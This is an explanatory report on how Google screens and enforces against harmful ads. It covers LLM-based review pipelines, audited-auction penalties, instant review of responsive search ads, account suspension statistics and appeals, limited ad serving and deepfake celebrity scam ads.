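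Google already makes similar measurements on YouTube. Since 2021 YouTube has published a "violative view rate", an estimate of the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules, based on reviewers' checks of a random sample of views. For the last quarter of 2020 it was 0.16% to 0.18%. YouTube also has an "Advertiser Safety Error Rate", which concerns the videos next to which ads appear and is intended to help protect advertisers from bad videos. Google had an independent auditor examine that metric for accreditation by the Media Rating Council. Google publishes no equivalent measure of how well it protects viewers from bad ads.

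### Making harmful ads unprofitable

Random checks could also deter harmful advertisers. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a platform audit some advertisers after the auction and charge them a penalty that depends on the harm their ads do to others. An ordinary auction accounts only for what an ad is worth to the advertiser, so a very profitable scam can outbid an honest shop.

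The paper gives each advertiser a private value v and an effect e on other people, which is negative if the ad does harm. The ad's total contribution to society is v + e. Suppose a scammer has v = 2 and e = −3, while an honest shop has v = 1 and e = 1. In an ordinary auction the scammer wins, and society loses 1.

Parker and colleagues study two kinds of penalty. One applies to everyone who enters the auction. It can make entering unprofitable for harmful advertisers, but it doesn't change how much the remaining advertisers bid. The other applies only to winners. If the expected penalty equals the harm, and helpful ads get a matching reward, each advertiser's best bid is v + e. The scammer would have to bid −1 and so stays out, while the shop bids 2 and wins. The platform doesn't have to audit every winner. If it checks one in ten, it can charge ten times the harm.

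The proof assumes that audits measure harm correctly, and the paper shows that the scheme can backfire when they don't. In its example, the platform audits one advertiser in ten and penalizes 50% of the harmful advertisers it audits, but also 40% of the helpful ones. The penalty must exceed 40 to drive out the scammer, but the honest shop has less to gain from advertising and leaves once the penalty passes 25, so the platform would lose the shop before the scammer.

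To test the idea, the paper simulated auctions using 11,853 posts from X, many of which were probably not ads. It used engagement as a proxy for an ad's value and users' fact-checking notes as a proxy for its harm. Audits improved total welfare in nearly all the settings. As an illustration only, the paper scaled the gain up to political ads on one large platform and got roughly $1 million to $10 million a month.

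Google would also have trouble collecting the penalties. A large penalty would worry an established company, but a scammer with a stolen card and a disposable account can disappear. Google would need to take a deposit or reliably identify the advertiser. Even without penalties, the audits would be useful if Google chose the ads at random and published the results, because they would provide the sample needed to estimate U.

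## How Google uses language models to review advertisements

Google has not published the design of the system that reviewed its ads in 2025. Between 2024 and 2026, its engineers published papers on related methods, with steps and test results that the *Ads Safety Report* leaves out. An LLM can judge many ads better than older software can, but running a large one on every ad costs too much and takes too long, and much of this work addresses that problem.

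### The 2024 pipeline

Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) described in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* how Google cut the number of images an LLM needs to check. Their pipeline handled only image ads, and they tested it on one policy, "Non-Family Safe", which restricts nudity, sexually suggestive pictures and sexual merchandise.

The cut saves a lot of computing time. At a hypothetical speed of one second per image, a computer would take almost 13 years to check 400 million images, but less than five days to check 400,000.

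Suppose a sex shop uploads a new banner. Google's software turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that similar images get similar lists. If the banner's list is close enough to that of a known violation, the software adds the banner to a pool of suspected violations for an LLM to review. It can also add the banner because the shop's account has broken the rules before, or because an older model that uses less compute gives the banner a high score. The older model doesn't have to be very precise, since a false alarm only leads to one extra LLM review.

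The pipeline then drops images from the pool if the LLM reviewed them on an earlier day, they are no longer active, or they already have a label. It also removes duplicates, so if the shop used the banner in 30 ads, one copy remains. It then samples remaining images that differ from one another. If the shop made 40 versions of the banner with slightly different colors, the LLM may receive only one of them.

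Beforehand, policy experts had written several versions of a question for the LLM, such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?", and tested them on a small set of labeled images. They kept the best version and improved it by soft-prompt tuning, which adds a short string of numbers to the written question and adjusts them in training until the model gives more correct answers. People can't interpret these numbers. The team needs to do this only once for each policy.

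The pipeline gives the LLM the banner and the prompt together, then reduces the answer to yes or no. It applies a "yes" to stored images that are nearly identical, including the shop's other 39 versions of the banner. Google also stores the banner, so if another advertiser uploads almost the same picture a week later, the software can label it without using the LLM.

Finally, all the new labels go back to the first step as known violations, which widens the search with each round. For example, a banner from a different shop may not be close enough to count as a copy but may look similar enough to join the next pool of suspected violations.

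Qiao and colleagues ran the pipeline on 400 million ad images collected over 30 days, of which about 400,000 reached the LLM. Spreading the labels doubled the number of ads marked as violations. The pipeline labeled about twice as many images as an older model without an LLM, with higher precision, although the paper gives no precision figure for either.

Overall, the pipeline helped remove more than 15% of the impressions (times users would have seen an ad) from image ads that violated this policy. Other systems may have stopped some of the rest, but the paper doesn't give that number or explain how the team estimated the total. Still, the result shows that Google can measure its enforcement in impressions, which it doesn't do in its annual report.

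The design has two weak points. The LLM never reviews an image that resembles no known violation, comes from a clean account and gets a low score from the older model. And when the LLM makes a mistake, the pipeline copies it to every near duplicate.

### Finding violations from written descriptions

Searching by similarity works poorly for a new rule, because Google has few known violations to compare new ads with. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses sentences instead of example images. Policy experts and an LLM describe pictures that break a rule and similar pictures that don't. For a tobacco rule, the descriptions might include "a person holding a lit cigarette" and "smoke rising from a campfire". The experts then review the images that best match each description, and the team removes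 descriptions that often match the wrong ads.

The method depends on a type of embedding that represents sentences and images as comparable lists of numbers, so software can measure how well an image fits a description. The system automatically flags a new image if it matches clearly more forbidden descriptions than permitted ones, and passes it if it matches clearly more permitted ones. Unclear images go to an LLM, and those on which the LLM has low confidence go to a person.

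In a test on tobacco images, 90.8% of the ads that the new method flagged were real violations, compared with 89.1% for an existing model. Of all the violations that either method found, the new one caught 63.4% and the existing one 48.2%. These shares add up to 111.6%, so the two methods had only 11.6% of the violations in common. If Google had replaced the existing model with the new method, it would have missed more than a third of these violations. The figures leave out any tobacco ads that both methods missed.

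Luo and colleagues report that the approach led to the removal of millions of ads. But like the earlier pipeline, it assesses each picture mostly in isolation.

### Looking at the whole advertiser

A nudity filter could repeatedly flag a charity's ads for breast exams, even though anyone who knew the charity would see that the ads were harmless. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tried to give a language model this kind of background on advertisers. They also wanted more consistent decisions, because bad advertisers submit many similar ads in the hope that some get through.

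The method starts with advertisers whose ads the existing filters seem to flag too often. An advertiser may have thousands of ads, so the system selects the most relevant ones, including some already labeled and some Google had flagged by mistake. It combines these with information about the advertiser's website, its targeting and, where available, its entry in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, companies and other things. Gemini 1.0 Ultra then summarizes the advertiser, describes what it sells and decides whether it violates the Non-Family Safe policy. The prompt includes the policy and examples of what it does and doesn't cover.

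The team labeled several hundred advertisers by hand and divided them into three groups. They used two groups to find mistakes and improve the prompt, and kept the third for the final test. After two rounds of changes, the model reached 95% accuracy. Of the advertisers it cleared, 97% were good, and it cleared 95% of the good ones.

These are strong results from a small test. If the last group contained 100 advertisers (the paper doesn't give the number), the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 98% because of sampling error. The three percentages are consistent with each other only if between half and four fifths of the advertisers were good, so a program that cleared every advertiser would have been right 50% to 80% of the time. The paper reports no results from live enforcement.

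The model can also draw on what it learned about a brand during training. This helps a famous retailer more than a new camera shop that nobody has written about. It could help criminals too, if they take over the account of a reputable business.

Wallace and colleagues focused on clearing good advertisers but noted that their method could easily be extended to identify bad ones. Google says its 2025 system weighs an advertiser's history as well as its ads, which is the same basic idea. Nobody outside the company knows whether that system developed from the method Wallace and colleagues described.

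### Training with fewer examples

Scams and Google's rules both change quickly. Campaign Asia's *Ad block party*, an article on Google's use of LLMs in 2024, noted that earlier machine learning models needed huge datasets. This made them slow to update. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, August 2025) described a way for Google's ads teams to train a model on a few hundred well-chosen examples.

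To identify clickbait, for example, an LLM with no special training first sorts a large number of ads into clickbait and harmless ads, making many mistakes. The software then groups similar ads within each category and looks for places where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless one. From these overlaps, it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels, and human experts decide the correct label for each ad. These borderline ads are the most informative for training.

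Google randomly splits the experts' answers into two sets, one for training the model and one for testing it. The improved model then sorts the ads again, and the process repeats until the model either stops improving or agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another.

To measure agreement, Krause and Chang used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

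A kappa of 1 means two reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. If each reviewer labels 5% of ads clickbait at random, they will agree on 90.5% of the ads, mostly because both call nearly everything harmless. If reviewers with the same 5% rate actually agree on 95% of the ads, kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47.

The experiment used two small Gemini models on an easier and a harder task. A small model has relatively few parameters, the values that training adjusts.

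| Model and task | Kappa after about 100,000 crowdsourced labels | Kappa after 250 to 450 expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, while the larger one improved by 55% to 65%. Neither came close to the experts, but the test consisted largely of borderline ads, and both models would probably agree with the experts more often on ordinary ones.

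The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, which according to Krause and Chang needed up to 10,000 times less data for equal or better quality. They gave no test results for those systems. In this experiment, the number of training examples fell by a factor of roughly 220 to 400.

Another way to keep up is to change the prompt and leave the model as it is. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of retrieval, in which software looks up relevant labeled examples and gives them to the LLM along with the new ad. When reviewers discover a new trick, they can add examples of it to the collection, and enforcement can start within days.

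None of these methods helps if the reviewers aren't sure what a rule means. *Agile Deliberation* (2025), a study by Google Research and the University of Washington, found through interviews with content moderators that people often start with a vague idea and refine it as they look at examples. The study's software breaks the idea into smaller parts and shows the user borderline images. The resulting image classifiers scored 7.5% higher on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, than classifiers built on an automatic breakdown, and over 3% higher than when people did the work by hand.

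### Review at submission

Google says it made a bigger change in 2025. According to Mir, Sharma told reporters that the company had rethought ad safety "from a ground-up perspective" rather than just adding Gemini to its existing systems. One result was instant review of responsive search ads, which replaced a queue that could take minutes. Google says that by the end of 2025 this covered "the majority" of such ads created in Google Ads, which could be any share above half.

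Faster review clearly helps honest advertisers. The owner of the camera shop can fix a headline while still writing the ad, instead of learning later that Google has rejected it. The benefit to users is less certain. If an ad can't run until it passes review, a one-minute review protects people as well as a one-millisecond review. Faster review prevents exposure to harmful ads only if some ads used to run before the check was complete, and Google hasn't said how often that happened.

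Fast reviews may even help scammers a little, because someone who gets an immediate answer can keep changing an ad's wording until it passes. Google could treat repeated rejections as a warning sign. Its systems do consider account behavior, but Google hasn't said whether they look for this pattern.

Google planned to bring instant review to more ad formats during 2026, which Sharma named as one of three priorities for the year. By early December 2026, the company did not appear to have announced instant review for any other format. Images and videos are probably harder to review instantly because they contain far more data than a few lines of text.

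### How a check can take milliseconds

A large language model usually takes longer than a few milliseconds to answer, and Google hasn't explained how it solved this problem. It may have used the large model to train a smaller one. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that does this for a different task, checking whether an ad is offensive when shown alongside a particular search.

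For example, an ad for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless by itself but inappropriate if it appears for a search for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. Google can't catch this when the advertiser submits the ad, because nobody has made the search yet. Google has to check just before the auction, and it checks about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day, or more than a million a second.

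Offensive pairs are rare, so the team began with a small number that people had labeled and searched for similar ads, much as the 2024 pipeline did. They trained a Gemini model on the results. The Gemini model then labeled billions of pairs, and the team trained a much smaller model on those labels alone. The smaller model runs on about 100 ordinary processors and 10 of Google's AI chips. It filters out roughly one offer in 10,000, though a rejected ad can still appear for other searches.

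In a live experiment, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with an older small model, without increasing false positives. Another, larger Gemini model judged the results. Because Gemini models both taught and graded the student, they could make the same mistakes. The team gave the teaching and grading models different structures to reduce that risk. A panel of policy experts also settled cases where the grading model and individual experts disagreed, and it agreed with the model more often. Kumar and colleagues say that the system works best in English and other major languages.

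Google could have trained a similar small model to check text ads at submission. It could also store earlier decisions and look them up when an advertiser enters the same text again. Either method would be fast enough, but there is no public evidence that Google uses either for this purpose.

### Why assembled ads are hard to review

Responsive search ads were a difficult format to start with because an advertiser can enter up to 15 headlines and 4 descriptions, and Google's software chooses which to show and in what order. Each ad shows one to three headlines at the top and one or two descriptions below, according to Google's *About responsive search ads*.

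With three headlines and two descriptions, the number of ordered combinations is:

(15 × 14 × 13) × (4 × 3) = 2,730 × 12 = 32,760

Including the shorter versions brings the total to 47,280, which still leaves out some versions. A headline can also appear at the start of a description, and up to two unused headlines can become extra links below the ad. Some of these links can come from another ad in the same group.

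Whether an ad is misleading can depend on which pieces of text the software combines. Suppose the camera shop enters the headlines "Free Vintage Camera" and "When You Spend $500". Together they describe a real offer, but if the software shows only the first, readers could wrongly think they can get the camera without buying anything.

The advertiser can prevent this by pinning text to a fixed position. If the shop pins one headline to the first position, 2,184 full-length combinations remain. Google tells advertisers to pin any text that must always appear, such as a legal disclaimer, but warns that pinning can hurt an ad's performance.

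However, a reviewer can check the pieces of text instead of all 32,760 combinations. Headlines can have up to 30 characters and descriptions up to 90, so the text totals at most 810 characters, about the length of a long paragraph. An LLM could process it all at once and be instructed to look for any piece that would be misleading without the others. A keyword filter could also check the pieces, but it couldn't detect that "Free Vintage Camera" is misleading without the second headline. Google hasn't said whether its system checks pieces, combinations or both.

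Google's own software can create more versions of an ad. *Asset optimization* (Rijo, 2026) describes settings that let AI rewrite text, change images and videos, and replace the landing page in Performance Max, a type of campaign that runs across Google's services. Most of these settings are on by default. Users may therefore see wording that the advertiser never entered, and checking only the original text would miss any problem that the rewriting introduced.

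### Judging intent

Google's models assess the ad, its landing page and the advertiser's account. Mir quotes Sharma's example of a scammer who quickly builds a new website. The site has little reputation, and its content or appeals to the visitor may also look suspicious.

Some invented numbers show why the combination is useful. Suppose 1 in 100 new ads is a scam. A new account is 8 times as common among scams as among honest ads, while a new website and an offer that looks too good to be true are each 10 times as common. If the clues are independent, the probability that an ad is a scam changes like this:

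| What the system has found | Probability of a scam |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| New account | 7% |
| New account and new website | 45% |
| New account, new website and suspicious offer | 89% |

No single clue would justify blocking the ad, but all three together make a strong case. The true probability would be lower than 89%, though, because the clues overlap. Most people who open a new account for a new business also have a new website. A real camera shop that has just opened and is holding a big launch sale would also show all three clues, so mistakes are likely to affect businesses like it. Google says that its new systems are better at telling such businesses from scammers, and that mistaken suspensions fell by 80% in 2025.

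Google also says that its models analyze "hundreds of billions of signals". This probably counts individual pieces of data across all ads and accounts, since there can't be hundreds of billions of different kinds of signal. Google doesn't define the term, so the number is of little use in judging how good the decisions are.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published more detail on how a system can compare an ad with its landing page. In Ahmed, Qin and Huang's *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model writes a summary of the ad and another of the page it leads to. A second model receives only the summaries and decides whether the page delivers what the ad promises. A human reviewer can read the same summaries to find where a decision went wrong.

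The researchers trained the system on about 120,000 ads and tested it on about 2,000. Its F1 score for identifying legitimate ads was 23.6% higher than that of a general model given written instructions but no extra training. The judging model did almost as well when all its examples of misleading ads were artificial, so a company could start enforcing a new rule before collecting real violations.

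Ahmed and colleagues argue that the 2024 Google pipeline needs retraining for each new policy because it uses one model both to interpret an image and to apply the rule. This criticism is partly fair, because Google had to tune a new prompt for every policy, but that takes much less work than retraining a model. A weakness of Meta's approach is that the second model can't detect anything the summaries leave out.

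Cloaking remains a problem for both companies. Meta's test used several separately collected copies of some landing pages and counted an ad as misleading if any copy was misleading. This helps if a scammer's server shows the crawler the real page at least once, but if the server detects the crawler every time, the summary will describe a harmless page.

### User reports and human reviewers

Users see the page a scammer meant for them, so their reports can reveal what a crawler misses. Google says Gemini contributed to a fourfold rise in the user reports the company acted on in 2025, but it gives neither the number of reports nor the share that led to action. It also doesn't define "action", which might mean removing an ad or only completing a review.

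The increase could therefore mean that Google acted on a larger share of reports, or only that it received more of them. Suppose Google received a million reports in 2024 and acted on 100,000, then acted on 400,000 in 2025. If it again received a million reports in 2025, the share rose from 10% to 40%. If it received 4 million, the share stayed at 10%, and the number of reports without action rose from 900,000 to 3.6 million. In an audit called AdLens, outside researchers tested how Google responds to reports.

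Reports can also count against an advertiser's impressions under the June 2026 policy change, which Osmundson (2026) covered in *Google's Limited Ad Serving Update Raises Questions About Advertiser Qualification*. A competitor could try to exploit this by filing false reports, so Google has to judge the reports as well as the ads.

Human reviewers still handle the harder cases, such as those that require understanding an ad's context, according to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*. Sharma said the area that needs human judgment is now "a lot smaller", but Google doesn't publish how many decisions people make or how often they overrule the software.

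Sending people only the hard cases saves time, but it can hide some of the worst mistakes. For example, the tobacco system sent an image to a human reviewer only if the LLM had low confidence, so nobody checked any images it misclassified with high confidence. To catch such mistakes, Google would need people to check a random sample of the high-confidence decisions as well. The company may do so, but it hasn't published any results for its 2025 system.

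### Google's own ad-making tools

Google sells advertisers AI tools that write text and create images, so it also has to stop scammers from using them. According to Mir, Sharma said that the company builds these tools to follow its ad policies and tests them "in a very adversarial manner", meaning that testers try to make them produce ads that break the rules.

Google's global announcement says that bad actors use generative AI to create deceptive ads. The Australian version, *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, says they use "third parties' generative AI tools". This wording suggests that Google's own tools aren't part of the problem, but the announcement offers no evidence for that.

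An ad-making tool could help a scammer even if it follows the rules perfectly. If someone asks for an ad for a camera sale, the text will be harmless whether or not the cameras exist. The tool would need information about the business to tell a real sale from a scam. Google collects some of that information for its reviews, but it hasn't said whether its ad-making tools use it.

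## Suspended accounts and mistaken suspensions

Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023 and 39.2 million in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), and 24.9 million in 2025. The 2025 figure was 36% below 2024's unusually high total but still about twice that of 2023, when, according to Lennox, the number had already nearly doubled.

Bose (2025) reported in *Google removes 10.7 mn election ads in 2024* that most of the accounts Google closed in 2024 never showed an ad. A scammer who loses such an account can open another under a different name, and each one Google closes adds to the total. The 39.2 million closed accounts may therefore belong to a much smaller number of people.

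The figures by country don't explain the peak. John Horn, who runs the advertising agency StubGroup, points out in *I Analyzed Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report. Here's What They're Not Saying* (2026) that Google's 2024 report gave 39.2 million suspensions as both the world total and the US figure. He suspects that the US figure was wrong. For 2025, the 14 markets with their own summaries add up to about 11.3 million suspensions, less than half the total.

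### Why Google closed fewer accounts in 2025

Google explains that it now more often acts on individual ads and leaves the account open. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that Sharma credited advertiser verification and more granular enforcement with reducing mistaken suspensions by 80%. If the camera shop has 20 ads and one contains a false promise, Google can block that ad and let the other 19 run.

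Fewer mistakes can't account for most of the 14.3 million drop in suspensions, though. For an 80% cut in mistakes to produce the whole drop, Google would have had to suspend nearly 18 million accounts by mistake in 2024, or 46% of the total, and nothing suggests that it was wrong that often. Most of the drop must therefore come from accounts that Google would have been right to close, either because fewer of them existed or because Google left them open and blocked their ads. Scam-linked accounts made up only about 1 million of the drop.

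### Strikes, warnings and immediate suspension

How much notice an advertiser gets depends on the policy it breaks. For 15 policies, including those on tobacco, clickbait, personal loans and several kinds of weapons, Google uses a strike system that freezes an account for three days, then seven, before suspending it. Under Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations*, the first violation brings only a warning, and the advertiser's other ads keep running. Google counts strikes separately for each policy, and after the first strike, an advertiser gets another only for breaking the same policy within 90 days of the last strike.

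The three-day and seven-day holds are minimums. Each hold continues until the advertiser either wins an appeal or fixes the ads and signs a form acknowledging the violation.

Under most other policies, Google gives no strikes, only seven days' warning before suspension, but it suspends accounts for egregious violations without warning. *Egregious violation* (Rijo, 2026) lists the policies whose violation Google treats as egregious, including those on cloaking, malicious software, counterfeit goods, trade sanctions and false information given during verification. The label can vary between Google's products. Dishonest pricing leads to immediate suspension in Merchant Center, which handles shopping listings, but to a seven-day warning in Google Ads.

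A suspension is permanent unless the advertiser appeals successfully. Advertisers have at least six months to appeal and must file a separate appeal for each account. Google reinstates accounts only in "compelling circumstances, such as in the case of a mistake". Some advertisers must verify their identity before they can appeal, and those who fail three times lose the right to appeal. An honest owner whose documents don't match the business's records could therefore stay suspended without Google ever reviewing the original accusation.

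### What a mistake costs a business

When Google mistakenly suspends the account of a shop that depends on search ads, the shop immediately loses most of its new customers but still has to pay rent and wages. Its losses depend mainly on how long Google takes to correct the mistake.

In the spring of 2023, five agency ad buyers described a wave of wrongful suspensions in AdExchanger's *With Dread, Advertisers Report A Wave Of Mistaken Google Account Suspensions*. One spent most of a day trying to reach a Google employee, who immediately saw that an automated system had wrongly flagged suspicious payment activity. Google restored most of the accounts within a day, but one advertiser had been locked out for more than a week because a verification link had expired. A Google spokesperson acknowledged the errors and said "over-flagging may occur".

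Horn describes a better-documented case in Search Engine Land's *Google Ads' three-strikes system*, involving a client that sold ceremonial swords for military dress uniforms. Google bans ads for combat swords but allows them for unsharpened ceremonial ones, yet it sent the seller a warning. The seller explained the mistake and added disclaimers to its product pages, but Google still issued a strike, which stopped all the seller's ads.

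Google rejected two appeals while the business lost revenue, though Horn doesn't say how much. The seller finally acknowledged a violation that, in Horn's view, had never happened, because that was the only way to get the ads running again. It also put a disclaimer at the bottom of every page of its website and received no further strikes. StubGroup sells help with such disputes, so Horn has an interest in showing how badly they can go, but Horn's description is specific and the policy does permit the swords.

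The case also shows why an innocent advertiser might confess. According to Horn, Google usually takes at least five business days to review an appeal against a strike, and the ads don't run during the review. An advertiser who admits to a first strike can advertise again after three days.

### The announcements of November 2025 and April 2026

Google had announced the improvement five months before its annual report, on 13 November 2025 according to PPC Land. In *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions*, Google wrote that it had cut incorrect suspensions by "over 80%", was handling appeals 70% faster and was resolving 99% of them within 24 hours. Speed matters to a business with no ads running, but resolved appeals include rejected ones, so the 99% figure doesn't show whether the decisions were correct.

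In April 2026 Google wrote that Gemini had helped it reduce incorrect suspensions "by 80% last year". This is probably the same result as in the November post, which describes changes made "over the past several months". A change made partway through a year has a smaller effect on the yearly total. Suppose Google made 100 mistakes a month until the end of June 2025 and 20 a month after that. The monthly number would have fallen by 80%, but the 2025 total would be 720, only 40% below the previous year's 1,200. To cut the yearly total by 80%, Google would have needed most of the improvement by early 2025, or a monthly drop of more than 80% later. The April figure therefore probably compares two points in time rather than two full years, but Google doesn't specify.

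### What an 80% reduction can mean

Even if the figure compares 2025 with 2024, it could describe either the number of mistaken suspensions or their share of all suspensions. The difference matters because total suspensions also fell, from 39.2 million in 2024 to 24.9 million in 2025, or 63.5% of the 2024 total.

- If the number of mistakes fell by 80%, mistakes per suspension fell to 0.20 / 0.635 = 31.5% of their earlier level, a drop of about 69%.
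- If mistakes per suspension fell by 80%, the number of mistakes fell to 0.20 × 0.635 = 12.7% of its earlier level, a drop of about 87%.

Both would be large improvements, but they aren't enough to work out how many businesses Google still suspends by mistake, because the company has never published a starting figure. The next table uses three invented starting figures.

| Share of 2024 suspensions that were mistakes (invented) | Mistakes in 2024 | Mistakes in 2025 if their number fell by 80% | Mistakes in 2025 if their share fell by 80% |
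|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39,200 | 7,840 | 4,980 |
| 1% | 392,000 | 78,400 | 49,800 |
| 5% | 1.96 million | 392,000 | 249,000 |

The starting figure affects the number of mistaken suspensions far more than the choice between the two readings does. Google wrongly suspends a few thousand accounts a year if that figure is low, and hundreds of thousands, even after the improvement, if it is high.

It is also unclear which suspensions Google counts as incorrect. In its November post, the company mentions legitimate advertisers who were suspended because it misjudged them, and others who broke a rule by accident. Google says it made its policies clearer, which would mainly help those who break rules by accident. Its Ads Liaison, Ginny Marvin, emphasized the misjudged advertisers. According to Search Engine Journal, she said broad enforcement filters had caught many advertisers who followed the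 rules.

Horn is skeptical of the 80% figure. StubGroup still hears from a steady stream of wrongly suspended businesses, and in April 2026 it reported that the volume "has not noticeably dropped". This is weak evidence against Google's figure, since the firm deals with a tiny and unusual part of the market. If Google now corrects simple mistakes within a day, the advertisers who still pay for help will be those with difficult cases, and a growing firm could see more of them even as the total number of mistaken suspensions falls. Horn does agree that Google now catches more bad ads as they are created.

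### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Google learns of some mistakes when advertisers appeal. In discussing the 2023 figures, Lennox wrote that staff review each appeal and use any errors they find to improve the system. Google hasn't said whether its 80% figure is based on successful appeals, its own checks or both.

A count of successful appeals would leave out many mistaken suspensions. Suppose Google wrongly suspends 1,000 businesses in each of two years. In the first year, 600 appeal and 400 win. In the second, 300 appeal and 200 win. The count falls by half, although Google made just as many mistakes.

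New businesses are probably the least likely to appeal, because someone whose account Google closes at sign-up has no campaign to restore and may advertise elsewhere. Others, like the sword seller, appeal and lose. If Google treated a rejected appeal as proof that it was right, it would record the seller's case as a correct strike, and the seller's signed acknowledgment would seem to confirm it.

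Google could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of suspended accounts, whether or not their owners had appealed, and having new reviewers check them without seeing the original decision. Accounts closed at sign-up would need a separate sample. They were the majority in 2024, and if nearly all belonged to scammers, they would make the overall error rate look low even if Google often misjudged established businesses.

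### Blocking the ad or closing the account

Google can't be certain an advertiser is dishonest when it suspends an account. Suppose closing an honest shop's account costs the shop $1,000, and leaving a dishonest advertiser in place costs users $9,000. Suspension then does more good than harm if the chance that the advertiser is dishonest is above 10%.

Better review of individual ads changes this calculation. If Google can block enough of the dishonest advertiser's ads to prevent 90% of the harm, leaving the account open costs users only $900. Google should then suspend the account only if the advertiser is more than about 53% likely to be dishonest. The best argument for Google's new approach is that it spares honest businesses that merely look suspicious.

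The argument fails when the ad itself shows no sign of deception, as with a copied ad or a cloaked landing page. Blocking individual ads then prevents little harm, and the dishonest advertiser keeps an account that looks more trustworthy as it ages. A suspended advertiser may return under another name, but they have to start again with a new account.

Blocking individual ads instead of suspending accounts also shifts some of the mistakes from accounts to ads. A shop that Google would once have wrongly suspended might now have five good ads blocked, which is less harmful but isn't counted in the 80% figure. Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads* (April 2026) reported that some advertisers in the United Kingdom and the United States had recently received bulk disapproval alerts but found no real violation.

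### Limits on little-known advertisers

Limited ad serving, Google's cap on impressions, falls between blocking an ad and closing an account. Google introduced it in November 2023 as what Lennox called a "get-to-know-you" period for unfamiliar advertisers, and began applying it on YouTube in September 2024.

The June 2026 update extended the policy to searches that Google considers more likely to lead to bad experiences with ads. It covers ads with no branding and ads that mention other companies' brands. If the camera shop's ad says only "Vintage Cameras, Best Prices", Google may limit it because users can't tell who is selling. Google recommends starting the headline with the shop's web address.

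A limit reduces the harm to users from a scammer whom Google hasn't yet recognized. It is much milder than a suspension for an honest new advertiser, but it can be hard to get removed. Google advises limited advertisers to build "positive user engagement", which is difficult when fewer users see their ads. It says it can't predict how long this will take. Google can also reimpose a limit after lifting it.

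Scammers can get around the policy by using many accounts. If the limit were a hypothetical 1,000 impressions a day per account, someone with 50 accounts could still get 50,000. Scammers could also buy or steal an old account with a clean record, which might have no limit.

Mistaken limits are harder to notice than mistaken suspensions because the ads remain approved and Google notifies advertisers only if the policy affects a meaningful share of their impressions. Appeals go through a separate form. PPC Land notes that Google publishes no accuracy figure or typical response time for these decisions, and that the one step Google recommends throughout the policy is completing advertiser verification.

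## Fake celebrity endorsements and checks on advertisers' identity

Some scam ads use AI-made images, video or voices to suggest that a famous person endorses an investment or a product, which makes an unknown seller seem credible. Google's *A new way we’re helping others track frauds and scams online* lists high-return investments, fake giveaways and harmful apps among the things these scams promote. Other scam ads sell health products. CaraComp's *What Are Deepfakes* (2026) describes video ads in which an AI-made version of the American journalist Maria Shriver recommended a supplement for Alzheimer's disease. Shriver had never recorded or approved the ads. They may not have run on Google.

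During a Tesla event in November 2026, scammers ran a fake YouTube livestream with an AI-made Elon Musk, who promised to send back double any cryptocurrency that viewers paid in. Hundreds of customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase tried to pay within about two hours, according to CyberSec24's *Fake Elon Musk Livestream Pushes $4.7 Million Crypto Scam* (2026). The livestream wasn't a paid ad, so it wouldn't appear in Google's ad figures, but scammers use the same trick in ads.

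Coinbase says it blocked about 91% of the attempted transfers, stopping $4.7 million from being sent (Arntz, 2026, *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto*). If that percentage refers to value, about $460,000 got through, and people who paid through other companies may have lost more. One warning sign Coinbase's system detected was that the money was going to newly created wallets, a clue similar to the age of an ad account.

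### Google's response in 2024

In March 2024 Google added a rule to its misrepresentation policy. According to Search Engine Land's *Google announces Misrepresentation policy update*, the rule bans ads that pose as a public figure, brand or organization, or falsely claim a connection with one, to get people's money or information. Enforcement began a month later in France.

Google also assembled a team of more than 100 experts to work on countermeasures. Rodriguez reported that the company had permanently suspended over 700,000 accounts as a result, and that reports of these scam ads had fallen by 90% in 2024.

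The 700,000 accounts were less than 2% of all the accounts Google suspended that year, but equal to about 14% of the number it linked to scams. Some of them may not have used a celebrity's face. In a summary of Google's 2024 report, the law firm FKKS describes them as accounts that violated the new rule, which also covers impersonating companies.

The fall in reports is the more interesting figure because people can only report ads that reached them. But the number of reports depends on two things, how often people see fake endorsements and how often they recognize and report them. Suppose users see such ads 10 million times and report one showing in 10,000, which makes 1,000 reports. There are two ways the number could fall to 100:

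- Users see the ads only 1 million times and report them at the same rate.
- Users still see the ads 5 million times, but the fakes are so convincing that people report only one showing in 50,000.

People who believe an ad don't report it, at least until they have lost money. AI-made video improved quickly in 2024, so more convincing fakes may explain part of the fall in reports, though probably not a tenfold drop within a year. Google hasn't published the number of reports or said which months it compared. If it measured from the peak of a wave of scams, reports would have fallen somewhat anyway as the wave passed.

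Scammers may also have moved to other platforms, and reports to Google wouldn't show this. Google co-founded the Global Signal Exchange, where companies share information about scams, which could help other platforms recognize the same scammers.

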